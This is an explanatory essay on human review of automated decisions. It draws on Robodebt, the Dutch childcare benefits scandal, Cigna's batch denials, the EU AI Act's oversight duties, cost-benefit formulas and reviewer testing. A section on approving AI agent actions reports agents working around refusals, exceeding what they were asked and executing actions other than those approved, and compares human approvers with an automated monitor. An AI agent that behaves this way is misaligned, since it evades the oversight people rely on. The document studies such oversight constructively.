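Appeals didn't stop the scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. His rulings were never published, and the department neither challenged them nor stopped sending notices to other people. The government did not concede until November 2019, in the Federal Court, that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A judge later found that the government had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people without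 a legal basis. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### Criteria for prior review

Where the law leaves a choice, a deployer can decide whether a decision must wait for a human by considering how much harm a wrong decision would do, whether the decision is reversible, how urgent it is, how often the system is wrong, and whether a later appeal can repair the harm.

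Reversing a decision does not necessarily repair the harm it caused. A platform can reopen a driver's account with one click, but by then he will have lost weeks of income and may have sold his car. Appeals also do not help people who never file them. If only a tenth of wrongly refused people appeal, the deployer should judge its process mainly by what happens to the other nine-tenths.

Urgency can count for or against prior review. If a bank waits for an employee to check a suspicious transfer before blocking it, a thief may already have the money. When a patient requests surgery, a delay for review harms the patient it is meant to protect. The deployer should therefore consider who is harmed while the human decides.

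To estimate the error rate, the deployer can have experienced staff investigate a random sample of the system's proposed decisions in depth, before the system goes live and regularly afterwards. The deployer should also measure the rate separately for different groups of people. An overall rate of 2% could hide a rate of 20% among people with irregular incomes, whose cases might then need human review before a decision takes effect, even if most others don't.

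The US Supreme Court weighs similar criteria in deciding when someone must get a hearing before the government takes something away. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it considered what the person stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to go wrong, how much another safeguard would help, and how much that safeguard would burden the government. The majority held that disability benefits could stop before a hearing, unlike the welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. It reasoned that disability benefits didn't depend on poverty and that decisions about them rested largely on medical reports. Justice Brennan dissented, pointing out that after Eldridge's benefits stopped, his family lost their home and furniture and had to sleep in one bed, which back pay could not have repaired.

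Applied to some typical decisions, the criteria might give these results:

| Decision | Harm if it is wrong | Can an appeal repair it? | Cost of waiting | When a human should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a loan | Usually moderate | Mostly, if it is quick | Small | On appeal, within days |
| Stopping a welfare payment | Severe for anyone without savings | Often not | A few more payments | Before payment stops |
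| Closing a driver's account for low ratings | Loss of income | Only partly | Small, since ratings change slowly | Before the account closes |
| Denying urgent surgery | Possibly death | No | Grows by the hour for the patient | Before the denial, within a fixed time |
| Blocking a transfer that looks like theft | Small if the block is short | Yes | Very large, since the money may disappear | Within hours of an automatic hold |

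### A short, reversible hold

A deployer can have the system briefly pause the suspicious transfer so that a person can then decide what to do. This is a middle course between letting the system act alone and making it wait for a human before it does anything.

Suppose a bank's system flags transfers averaging €3,000, and 40% of them turn out to be theft. If the bank let them through before an employee could review them, it would lose about €1,200 per flagged transfer. If it instead held them for two hours, at a cost of €15 in inconvenience to each honest customer, the average cost would be €9 per flagged transfer. The bank would need a very good reason not to use the hold. But the same figures don't justify closing the customer's account, which could do far more harm to the 60% who did nothing wrong.

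A hold should cover as little as possible, so the bank should stop the one transfer and leave the rest of the account usable. A ride-hailing company that suspects a driver of taking a detour could withhold the disputed part of that fare instead of locking him out. The person should learn of the hold immediately and have a way to respond. The hold should end automatically if nobody reviews it in time. Otherwise, if the review team is understaffed, a two-hour hold can become a suspension of several weeks that no human decided on.

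Calling a decision a hold doesn't exempt it from the law. In the Uber decision, the Dutch authority objected to temporary deactivations as well as permanent ones. Losing two days' income may well be significant for someone who lives from day to day. A welfare agency should therefore be reluctant to put payments on hold. It can usually keep paying while an official investigates, and recover the money later if the suspicion proves correct.

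### When prior review pays

A hypothetical welfare agency uses a system that proposes 10,000 benefit suspensions a year, of which 6% are wrong. Each wrong suspension that takes effect costs €2,000, including the harm to the claimant and the work of correcting it. The agency could have an official review every case first, at €25 each. This would delay the 9,400 correct suspensions, costing €10 each in extra payments. Reviewers would also wrongly reverse 3% of the correct suspensions, at €500 each.

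| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing every case | 10,000 × €25 | €250,000 |
| Delaying correct suspensions | 9,400 × €10 | €94,000 |
| Wrongly reversing correct suspensions | 9,400 × 3% × €500 | €141,000 |
| **Total cost of prior review** | | **€485,000** |
| Harm avoided if reviewers caught every error | 600 × €2,000 | €1,200,000 |

Reviewers won't catch every error, and prior review breaks even only if they catch about 40% of them (€485,000 ÷ €1,200,000). At a detection rate of 60%, it prevents €720,000 of harm a year, for a net gain of €235,000. At 30%, the agency would lose €125,000 a year.

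An agency with other figures can use the general formula for the break-even detection rate:

d* = [c + (1 − p) × (w + r × L)] ÷ (p × H)

- c is the cost of reviewing one case.
- p is the share of proposed decisions that are wrong.
- w is the cost of delaying one correct decision.
- r is the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly reverse, and L is the cost of each.
- H is the cost of a wrong decision that takes effect.

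Whether prior review is worth its cost depends heavily on the error rate. If 12% of the suspensions were wrong, reviewers would need to catch only about 20% of the errors for the review to break even. At 3% they would need to catch 82%, and below about 2.5% prior review would cost more than it saved even if they caught every error.

The agency doesn't have to review every suspension. Suppose 2,000 of the suspensions involve irregular incomes, and these include 400 of the 600 errors. Reviewing only those cases costs €90,000, and the benefit exceeds the cost if reviewers catch more than about 11% of the errors in them. If they catch 60%, the net gain is €390,000, compared with €235,000 for reviewing everyone. But 200 of the other 8,000 suspensions would still be wrong, and those claimants would depend on a fast appeal.

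Better appeals also reduce the need for prior review. If a quick appeal process lowered the average harm of a wrong suspension from €2,000 to €1,200, the break-even detection rate would rise to 67%. The agency would also have to count the cost of those appeals.

The calculation counts every euro equally, no matter who loses it. The agency pays for reviews, while most of the harm falls on claimants, so a manager who looks only at the budget will underestimate the benefit of review. The average also hides extreme cases. The same €1,200,000 of harm could consist of 590 people losing €1,000 each and ten losing €61,000 each because they were evicted. An agency should try to identify the people at risk of eviction and review their cases first, even if review doesn't seem worth the money based on the total.

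The detection rate also depends on how long reviewers spend on each case. At €50 an hour, €25 buys half an hour of an official's time. If the agency halves that time, reviewers will probably catch fewer errors, so the 15-minute review may not be worth its cost even if the half-hour one is. The calculation also leaves out what reviewers learn. An official who keeps seeing the same error can get the rule changed, which helps people whose cases nobody reviewed. In Robodebt, changing the rule would have been worth more than all the individual corrections.

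A favourable total can't make an unlawful decision lawful either. If Article 22 requires a human, the agency can't avoid the duty by showing that review is too expensive.

### Whether people should have a right to a human decision

The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that there is no good general case for such a right. He considers grounds including accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and the complaint that machines don't treat them as individuals. Human officials often fail on all of these. They are inconsistent and biased, they rely on generalisations about groups, and they may give reasons that had little to do with their decision. Huq would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which roughly means a decision from a system that meets proper standards of accuracy and fairness.

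Letting people overrule a model that is more accurate than they are can make decisions worse. In the welfare example, reviewers who wrongly reverse 3% of the correct suspensions introduce 282 new errors. Total errors fall only if the reviewers catch more than 282 (47%) of the original 600. If they catch between 40% and 47%, prior review is still worthwhile even though it increases the number of errors, because a wrong suspension costs four times as much as a wrong reversal. If the system were wrong in only 2% of cases, even reviewers who caught all 200 errors would introduce 294 new ones.

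Huq's argument therefore gets stronger as models improve, but it is weaker if the reviewer can get evidence that the model lacks. The loan scorecard might predict repayment better than any loan officer and still refuse the applicant because of a false entry. An officer who sees her bank statements only needs to notice that she paid on time, even if the officer is worse at predicting repayment. The choice in such a case is between the model alone and the model together with someone who can check its facts. Experiments can show how well reviewers do this in practice.

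Defenders of a human decision also appeal to responsibility. A person whose benefits stop should be able to find someone who made the decision, can explain it and will answer for it. With an automated decision, the deployer may blame the provider, who may blame the data. Huq's side can reply that courts can hold the organisation liable without a human decision maker, as the tribunal did with Air Canada. That works for compensation, but a claimant facing eviction this week needs an official with the authority to restart her payments. However, an official who has 30 seconds per case is there mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how people with little control over an automated system can end up being blamed for its failures.

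One argument for human judges rests on dignity rather than accuracy. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, those who judge should be people who could face judgement themselves. A machine never risks prison or hunger, so on this view it should not judge people even if it makes fewer mistakes. This is persuasive for criminal sentences, which express a community's blame, but much less so for loans, where most applicants would probably prefer the more accurate decision. Human involvement also does little for dignity if an official only copies a score into a form.

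The most practical reply to Huq is that a model repeats its errors. Different loan officers make different mistakes, so an applicant wrongly refused by one can try another. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of reliable applicants. The chance that all ten wrongly refuse the same reliable applicant is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all use the same model. Loan officers share prejudices and training, so their errors are not fully independent, but they vary more than a single model's. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that employers who all adopt the same algorithm can together make worse hires, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement.

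High average accuracy doesn't help people whom every lender wrongly refuses for the same reason. A lender may be able to help them without having a human decide every application. Its staff can investigate a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed, and when they find a fault in the model, reopen every case the fault affected.

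## Giving reviewers enough context

The welfare agency with 10,000 suspensions a year gains from prior review only if its officials catch about 40% of the wrong ones. How many they catch depends partly on what the agency shows them. An official who sees only a name and a high score can't tell whether the score is right.

### Two reviews that could hardly find an error

From 2013, the Dutch tax authorities scored applications for childcare benefits by adding up points for several dozen risk factors. Not being a Dutch citizen raised the score. The authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who could label them fraudulent. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the civil servant got no information about why a score was high.

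Such an official knew that a computer had flagged this family, which was a reason for suspicion, but could not test that suspicion. If the file had shown that nationality contributed to the score, some officials might have objected. The parents couldn't help much either, because the authorities refused to tell them which information was wrong or missing. The model also learned from past applications that the authorities had classed as correct or incorrect, so a badly informed judgement could influence later scores. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes "a discriminatory loop" in which the system flagged people without Dutch nationality more often.

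The Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, a scandal that brought down the government in January 2021. Better files would not have prevented all of it, because even an official who fully understood the score would have had to apply the rules. Under those rules, a missing signature could oblige a family to repay large sums. If an alleged fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authorities assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused payment by instalments.

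Doctors at the US insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. They knew the reason for it, which was that an algorithm had found that the patient's diagnosis wasn't on Cigna's list for that test or procedure. But former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. Another doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which is less than ten seconds per claim even if she did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days.

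Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that the system lets doctors reject claims without examining them, and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings.

One of the denials was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient, Nick van Terheyden, lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified. The second Cigna doctor had evidently considered the records too, but applied a standard that hardly anyone could meet without first having the test. Reviewers therefore need a sensible rule as well as the evidence.

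### What the AI Act requires of a human overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Article 26 requires deployers to choose suitable overseers and support them. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, these duties start on 2 December 2027. The left-hand column below follows the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, and the right-hand column gives, for each requirement, something a deployer can put in the review file or provide with it.

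| What the Act requires | What the reviewer should get |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies (Article 14) | Known error patterns: how often the system is wrong, for whom, and what is unusual about this case |
| Remain aware of automation bias (Article 14) | The person's own statement, to read before seeing the score |
| Interpret the output correctly (Article 14) | The model's reasons, and the rule that turns the score into a decision |
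| Be able to disregard, override or reverse the output (Article 14) | The original evidence, and relevant facts the model did not see |
| Be able to stop the system (Article 14) | A way to halt similar decisions after finding a fault |
| Have competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) | The rule to apply, written authority to depart from the output, enough time, and an expert to ask |
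| Use relevant and representative input data, if the deployer controls it (Article 26) | The source and date of each value |

The right-hand column goes further than the text, which mentions neither original documents nor a statement from the affected person. Article 14 also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a clear screen and an override button are enough. But a reviewer without evidence against the output has no good reason to override it. Article 14 requires a separate check of each result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two trained people must confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

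The provider can supply much of the information on error patterns. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to state the system's tested accuracy, known circumstances that affect that accuracy and, when appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. This information is the same for every case, so the deployer can write it up once. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that US agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A reviewer needs perhaps a page of such a dossier. At the welfare agency, the most useful fact would be that 20% of the proposed suspensions involving irregular incomes are wrong, compared with 6% overall.

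Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If people have more time than that to appeal, deployers should keep the logs longer, or the reviewer may be unable to find out what data the system received.

### What information helps

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the image and sometimes also got an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. The researchers compared each judgement with the average view of five experienced chest specialists.

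Seeing patients' histories brought the radiologists' judgements 4.0% closer to the specialists' view. Seeing the AI's predictions brought no average improvement, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Their estimates did move about 18% closer to its predictions. This helped when the AI confidently ruled out a condition, but hurt when its prediction was uncertain. The researchers conclude that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall. The radiologists also treated its prediction as an independent second opinion, although both judgements were based on the same image.

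This is weak evidence for giving reviewers facts that the model did not see. The gain is small, and the specialists had also read the history, which may have favoured radiologists who had read it. The history also did not make radiologists better at using the AI's predictions. Before the radiologists began, the researchers had shown them the AI's accuracy figures and 50 worked examples, so general information about a system's performance may not be enough to teach people when to trust it.

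Other experiments tested whether people catch more errors if they can see how the model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with a simple formula's help. Some of the 1,250 participants in the first experiment saw the formula's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula's prediction was far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the weights stayed closer to that prediction than people who couldn't.

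The researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment with lower prices. In a later experiment, they added a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference almost disappeared. The weights had apparently distracted people from the apartment itself. The participants were laypeople with little at stake, so a loan officer might be more careful.

But the loan scorecard could easily distract a reviewer in the same way, because the reviewer can check every step of the sum without asking whether the applicant actually missed a payment. A printed calculation is therefore a good explanation for the applicant, who knows that she paid, but it gives a reviewer too little information to check the decision.

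Medical experts can be misled too. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Working alone, the clinicians chose the right diagnosis 73% of the time. A sound AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction. Deliberately biased models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in people aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. When these models highlighted the parts of the X-ray they had used, which had nothing to do with the illness, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two losses could be due to chance. The clinicians also had the patients' symptoms and test results, so independent evidence did not fully protect them from the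 models' errors.

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tried showing clinicians reference images of the condition the AI had proposed, so that they could make the comparison themselves. When the AI was right, this worked better than highlighting parts of the X-ray, which gave 65% accuracy, hardly more than the 64% with the AI's answer alone. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell substantially in every version, to about the same level as without AI. The drop may therefore have come from the AI making its mistakes on harder cases, rather than from clinicians trusting it too much.

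Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, coped better with a faulty system. The county's hotline records about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). For each call, a model uses administrative records to predict whether an investigation would end with the child being removed from home. A technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

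These workers had heard the caller describe what was happening to the child, information the model didn't have. That may be why they did better than the people pricing apartments, who had no information of their own. The study didn't vary what the workers knew, so it can't confirm this explanation. It also doesn't show that the supervisor's approval was harmless, since needing approval may have discouraged some justified overrides.

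The 2018 finding that seeing a model's workings doesn't help people catch its errors has held up fairly well, since both later medical studies point the same way. A 2023 version of the radiologist study, summarised in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), also found that radiologists didn't benefit from AI predictions, but it isn't independent confirmation because both versions come from the same project. The good result from Allegheny County is harder to generalise. In a 2026 Anthropic test, people approving an AI agent's commands caught only about one dangerous command in seven.

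### What to show first, and how much

Seeing the score first may influence how a reviewer interprets everything she reads afterwards. In another of the apartment experiments, people estimated every price before learning that a model would help them. They corrected its mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had. But the researchers were comparing separate experiments, and the radiologists' results don't support the idea that judging first helps. One group of 35 radiologists always judged a case without the AI before seeing its prediction, and the researchers found no evidence that order affected the quality of diagnoses.

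The order in which a reviewer sees information could still matter when her main job is to check facts. The lender could first show her the four values, where each came from, and what the applicant says about them. She would mark each value as confirmed, wrong or impossible to verify before seeing the score, recalculated with any corrections. Her notes would also help a Colorado deployer that has to prove its staff did more than follow a score.

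Too much information can make a reviewer miss an error as easily as too little. Across the first two apartment experiments, the people who saw all eight of the formula's weights made the worst estimates. A reviewer should start with a single page that gives the disputed point, the evidence on both sides and any value that would reverse the decision if it were wrong, with the full documents one click away.

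Whoever writes the summary has a great deal of influence. If a language model summarises the loan file as "the applicant missed one payment", it presents the credit bureau's allegation as fact. A better summary would be: "The credit bureau reports one missed payment. The applicant denies it. Nobody has checked." Each sentence should link to the document it relies on. The summary is often enough when the dispute is about one fact that a document can settle. The reviewer needs the full file if the case depends on medical judgement or someone's credibility, or if the affected person hasn't said anything yet and nobody knows what might be in dispute.

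Different kinds of review need different amounts of time per case. The radiologists spent an average of 2.79 minutes per patient, which may be plenty for one X-ray. In early 2022, Cigna's internal dashboards allowed four minutes for a prior authorisation, an insurer's advance approval of an expensive treatment. Doctors there complained that they couldn't do these cases well in that time, according to an article republished by PNHP, a group that campaigns for national health insurance.

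A deployer can find out how long reviews take by letting experienced staff work through a sample of files with no time limit. Suppose 90 of 100 files take five minutes and the other ten take 45. The average is nine minutes, but a nine-minute limit would cut short the review of the ten hard files, which probably include most of the real disputes. The deployer should plan for the average and let each case take as long as it needs. It also shouldn't rate reviewers by speed. Cigna, for example, sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

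### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI *agent* carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as email or a database, and may ask a person to approve some of those steps. The approver has to judge an action before it happens, often without having followed the earlier steps.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Suppose a welfare office tells an AI agent to clear a backlog of income queries. The agent writes to claimants whose records don't match, waits 14 days and then asks an official, "Update 312 cases to 'no response'?" The agent has permission to update cases, and the request looks harmless. But the payment system automatically stops benefits for anyone with that status, and 40 of the letters went to old addresses.

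Before she approves the update, the official needs to see four things:

- The goal, in the words of the person who set it. Nobody asked the agent to stop any benefits.
- The data the agent used, with sources and dates. This would show her that some of the addresses are years old.
- The actions so far, including any that someone refused. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal. Several participants had also seen agents do more than they were asked while staying within their permissions.
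- The effects, especially those that nobody can undo. Here 312 payments stop on Friday. The office could restart them the following week, but it couldn't undo an eviction.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends an approval screen with a plain-language summary of the action and an expandable panel showing the agent's reasons and earlier steps. The user can approve, reject or modify the action, and the agent pauses if nobody answers. This is a sensible design, but a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, so the software should compile the list of earlier steps from its logs. It should also limit the approval to these 312 cases and ask again if the cases change. Research cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* shows that the action an agent executes can differ from the one the user approved.

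A summary is enough if the office can undo the action before it affects anyone. To approve the drafting of 312 letters, the official could read the template and a few examples. To approve sending them, she would need to check the addresses. If she compared a random sample of ten with recent correspondence, she would have about a 75% chance of finding at least one of the 40 old addresses. Before she approves the status update, she should see the full list and the effect on each claimant, because a single wrong entry could leave someone unable to pay their rent.

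#### How frequent requests wear down attention

Few people could give such care to hundreds of requests a day. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent's actions through automatically. In 31, the request had given users too little information, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on their files. Some reports involved both.

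The largest set of usage figures comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of the coding agent approved 97% of its requests for permission. Most commands are safe, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

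Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers and auto mode together would have stopped 943, six more than auto mode alone.

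Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than real users because they had no code of their own to lose. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. The 89% also doesn't account for harmless commands that the automated check might block. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses a fairer design that measures both how much overreach each method blocks and how much of the required work still gets done. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these doubts to justify asking about every command.

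Experienced users seem to have reached a similar conclusion. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more often as they gained experience, The Decoder reports. But they also interrupted it more often when something looked unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. This kind of monitoring can work for programmers, who know their own code and suffer if it breaks, but the welfare official doesn't know the 312 claimants and won't notice when their money fails to arrive.

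The office should therefore ask her rarely and at the right moments. She could approve the plan at the start, when people seem to pay more attention, and then approve any action the office can't undo before it happens. Automated checks can handle the routine steps in between. She could also set rules in plain language, such as "never stop a payment without asking me", so that the agent asks only about matters the rules don't settle. The office shouldn't let software infer new permissions from her past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or habit rather than trust.

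### The review file for the refused loan applicant

The refused loan applicant has now told the lender that she made the payment on time. The lender could put together this file for the reviewer, in the order in which she should read it:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| The applicant's statement | "I paid the October bill for my card ending 4417 on time." |
| Original evidence | The bureau's entry, which reports that she missed the payment due on 14 October, and her bank statement, which shows €120 going to the card company on 12 October |
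| Facts the model did not see | Two years of rent payments, all on time |
| Known error patterns | Of 150 missed payments that applicants disputed last year, 30 turned out to be false |
| The model's reasons | The four values and their points, the score of 589, and the score of 614 without the missed payment |
| The rule to apply | Approve from 600, and accept a bank statement as proof of payment |
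| Authority | The reviewer may correct the value and approve the loan without asking a manager or waiting for the bureau |

The reviewer can see that the entry is false by comparing the bank statement with the bureau's record, which identifies the card and month to look for among dozens of transactions. The applicant's own statement gives the reviewer a reason to look, but someone who really had missed the payment could write the same sentence. The error patterns show that one in five disputed entries is false, but not whether this one is. The calculation shows that the entry decided the outcome, but it would look the same if the entry were true. The rent payments might help the applicant in a borderline case, though they have no bearing on what happened in October.

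If the lender had reviewed the refusal before it took effect, the file would have contained no statement from her. The lender might have had her last three months of bank statements to verify her income. But she applied in March, so they would have started in December, and even a careful reviewer could not have found the October payment in them. Before deciding, the lender would have had to ask her whether she had missed the October payment on that card.

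## Testing whether human review corrects errors

A good review file lets a reviewer find an error, but doesn't guarantee that she will. Nor can a deployer tell from the override rate. Suppose two officials at the welfare agency each review the same 1,000 proposed suspensions, of which 60 are wrong, and each official changes 50:

| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
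| Wrong suspensions corrected | 40 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Detection rate | 67% | 5% |
| Correct suspensions reversed | 10 of 940 | 47 of 940 |
| False reversal rate | 1.1% | 5% |
| Wrong outcomes after review | 30 | 104 |

Official B does no better than chance. Someone who reversed 50 suspensions at random would on average correct three wrong ones, because 6% of 50 is 3. B also leaves 104 wrong outcomes, compared with 60 for the system alone.

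The override rate does expose one kind of failure. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out, someone who never overrides a machine with a measurable error rate isn't reviewing its decisions. But an agency that responded by setting an override quota might just get more officials like B.

The agency therefore needs both the detection rate and the *false reversal rate*, which is the share of correct decisions that reviewers reverse. The detection rate alone isn't enough, because an official who reversed every suspension would score 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly argues that tests of how well people check AI-assisted work reward suspicion if they score only the errors people catch.

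### Separating skill from suspicion

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing review with signal detection theory. On this account, each file gives the reviewer some evidence that the decision is wrong. Wrong decisions usually produce stronger evidence than correct ones, but the two overlap, and the reviewer reverses a decision when the evidence passes her personal bar. Her *sensitivity* is how well she can tell wrong decisions from correct ones. Her *response bias* is how high she sets the bar. The standard formulas are:

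d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

- H is the detection rate and F is the false reversal rate.
- z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.43 for 67% and about −1.64 for 5%.
- d′ is sensitivity, which is 0 for someone who does no better than chance.
- c is response bias. Above 0, the reviewer leans towards leaving decisions alone.

Official A has a sensitivity of 2.73 and a bias of 0.94. Official B has a sensitivity of 0 and a bias of 1.64.

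Suppose the agency urges A to be more suspicious, and her bias falls to 0.3 while her sensitivity stays the same. She would then correct about 51 of the 60 wrong suspensions but reverse about 45 correct ones. Wrong outcomes would rise from 30 to 54, but their total cost would fall from €45,000 to €40,500, because a wrong suspension costs the agency €2,000 and a wrong reversal only €500. The same advice would only lead B to reverse more decisions at random.

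With few cases, a rate can easily be 0 or 100%, which makes z infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total, so an official who catches all five errors gets a rate of 5.5 ÷ 6, or 92%.

### A test procedure

Many organisations may prefer a checklist to a test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives example items, such as whether there is a stop button and whether someone has told the reviewer about automation bias. A checklist costs little, but an agency could tick every box while its officials catch no errors. Testing real reviewers shows directly whether they correct errors, but it takes money and research skills. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* notes that current legislation doesn't define adequate human supervision, so the law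 doesn't settle how much testing is enough.

The welfare agency could run a test like this:

1. Insert cases with known errors into the normal queue. The agency can take closed cases in which an error later came to light and change the names and dates. It should also insert some correct suspensions that look odd, to measure false reversals. Officials should know that test cases exist but not which ones they are, and software must remove each test case before it triggers a letter or stops a payment.
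2. Have two officials separately judge a sample of real cases without seeing the score, while a third reviews the same cases in the usual way. The two blind judgements show how often officials disagree among themselves, and the third shows how far the score moves them.
3. Compare the detection and false reversal rates for different groups of claimants.
4. Record how long each review took and why the official decided as she did. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers, counts a "right-reason hit" only if the overseer names the actual fault. An official who restores a payment because the claimant "seems honest" has not found the averaging error, and will probably miss it next time.
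5. Repeat the test after each model update, with errors of the kind the new version makes.

Inserted errors should stay rare, because if they made up half the queue, officials would soon notice and look harder than usual. The blind judgements also matter when comparing groups. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose candidates from each group at equal rates. An employer that looked only at the assisted decisions might have blamed its staff's own prejudice.

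### How many errors to insert

Suppose the agency inserts 200 errors over a year and its officials catch 84, or 42%. The usual 95% interval is:

0.42 ± 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 200) = 0.42 ± 0.07

The true detection rate is therefore probably between about 35% and 49%. Prior review breaks even at about 40%, so this result doesn't show whether it is worth its cost. Narrowing the margin to three percentage points would take about 1,040 inserted errors, more than the 600 real ones the system makes in a year. But 200 are enough to expose a serious failure. If officials had caught only 40 of them, the interval would run from about 14% to 26%, clearly below break-even. At €25 a review, the 200 cases cost €5,000, plus the work of preparing them.

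Smaller groups give much less certain results. If half the inserted errors concern claimants born abroad, and officials catch 34 of those 100 errors and 50 of the other 100, the gap in detection rates is 16 percentage points, with an interval from 2.5 to 29.5. An official who catches eight of 20 errors has a detection rate between about 22% and 61%, so the agency shouldn't rank its staff on such figures. The interval for the whole agency is too narrow if a few officials reviewed most of the test cases, or if most of the inserted errors are of one kind.

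Testing after every update adds to the cost, and Langer, Lazar and Baum mention staff changes as another possible reason to retest. A reasonable compromise is a full test once a year and a smaller one, with about 50 inserted errors, after each update. The smaller test has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so it can detect a collapse in reviewers' performance but not a gradual decline.

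### When nobody agrees on the right answer

A bank statement shows whether the loan applicant missed a payment, but it is much harder to determine whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. Waiting to see what happens often doesn't help, because an applicant who never gets the loan can't show that she would have repaid it.

Researchers often use human judgements as the right answers. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, does this but acknowledges that the human labels may be wrong. When real errors are rare, even a few wrong labels can badly distort a measurement. Suppose a panel of experts labels the 1,000 suspensions and mislabels 5% of both the wrong and the correct ones. It will label 57 of the 60 wrong suspensions as wrong, but also 47 of the 940 correct ones, for a total of 104. A perfect reviewer would correct all 60 wrong suspensions but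 get credit for only 57 of the 104, a detection rate of 55%. This is a strong reason to rely mainly on errors the agency has inserted itself, because it knows the right answers for those.

For cases that depend on judgement, the agency can have three experienced officials investigate separately, without seeing the score and without a time limit. If they agree, their answer can serve as the standard. If they still disagree after discussing the case, the agency should leave it out of the detection rate and report how many cases it left out. A high number suggests that the rule is unclear, which is not the reviewers' fault.

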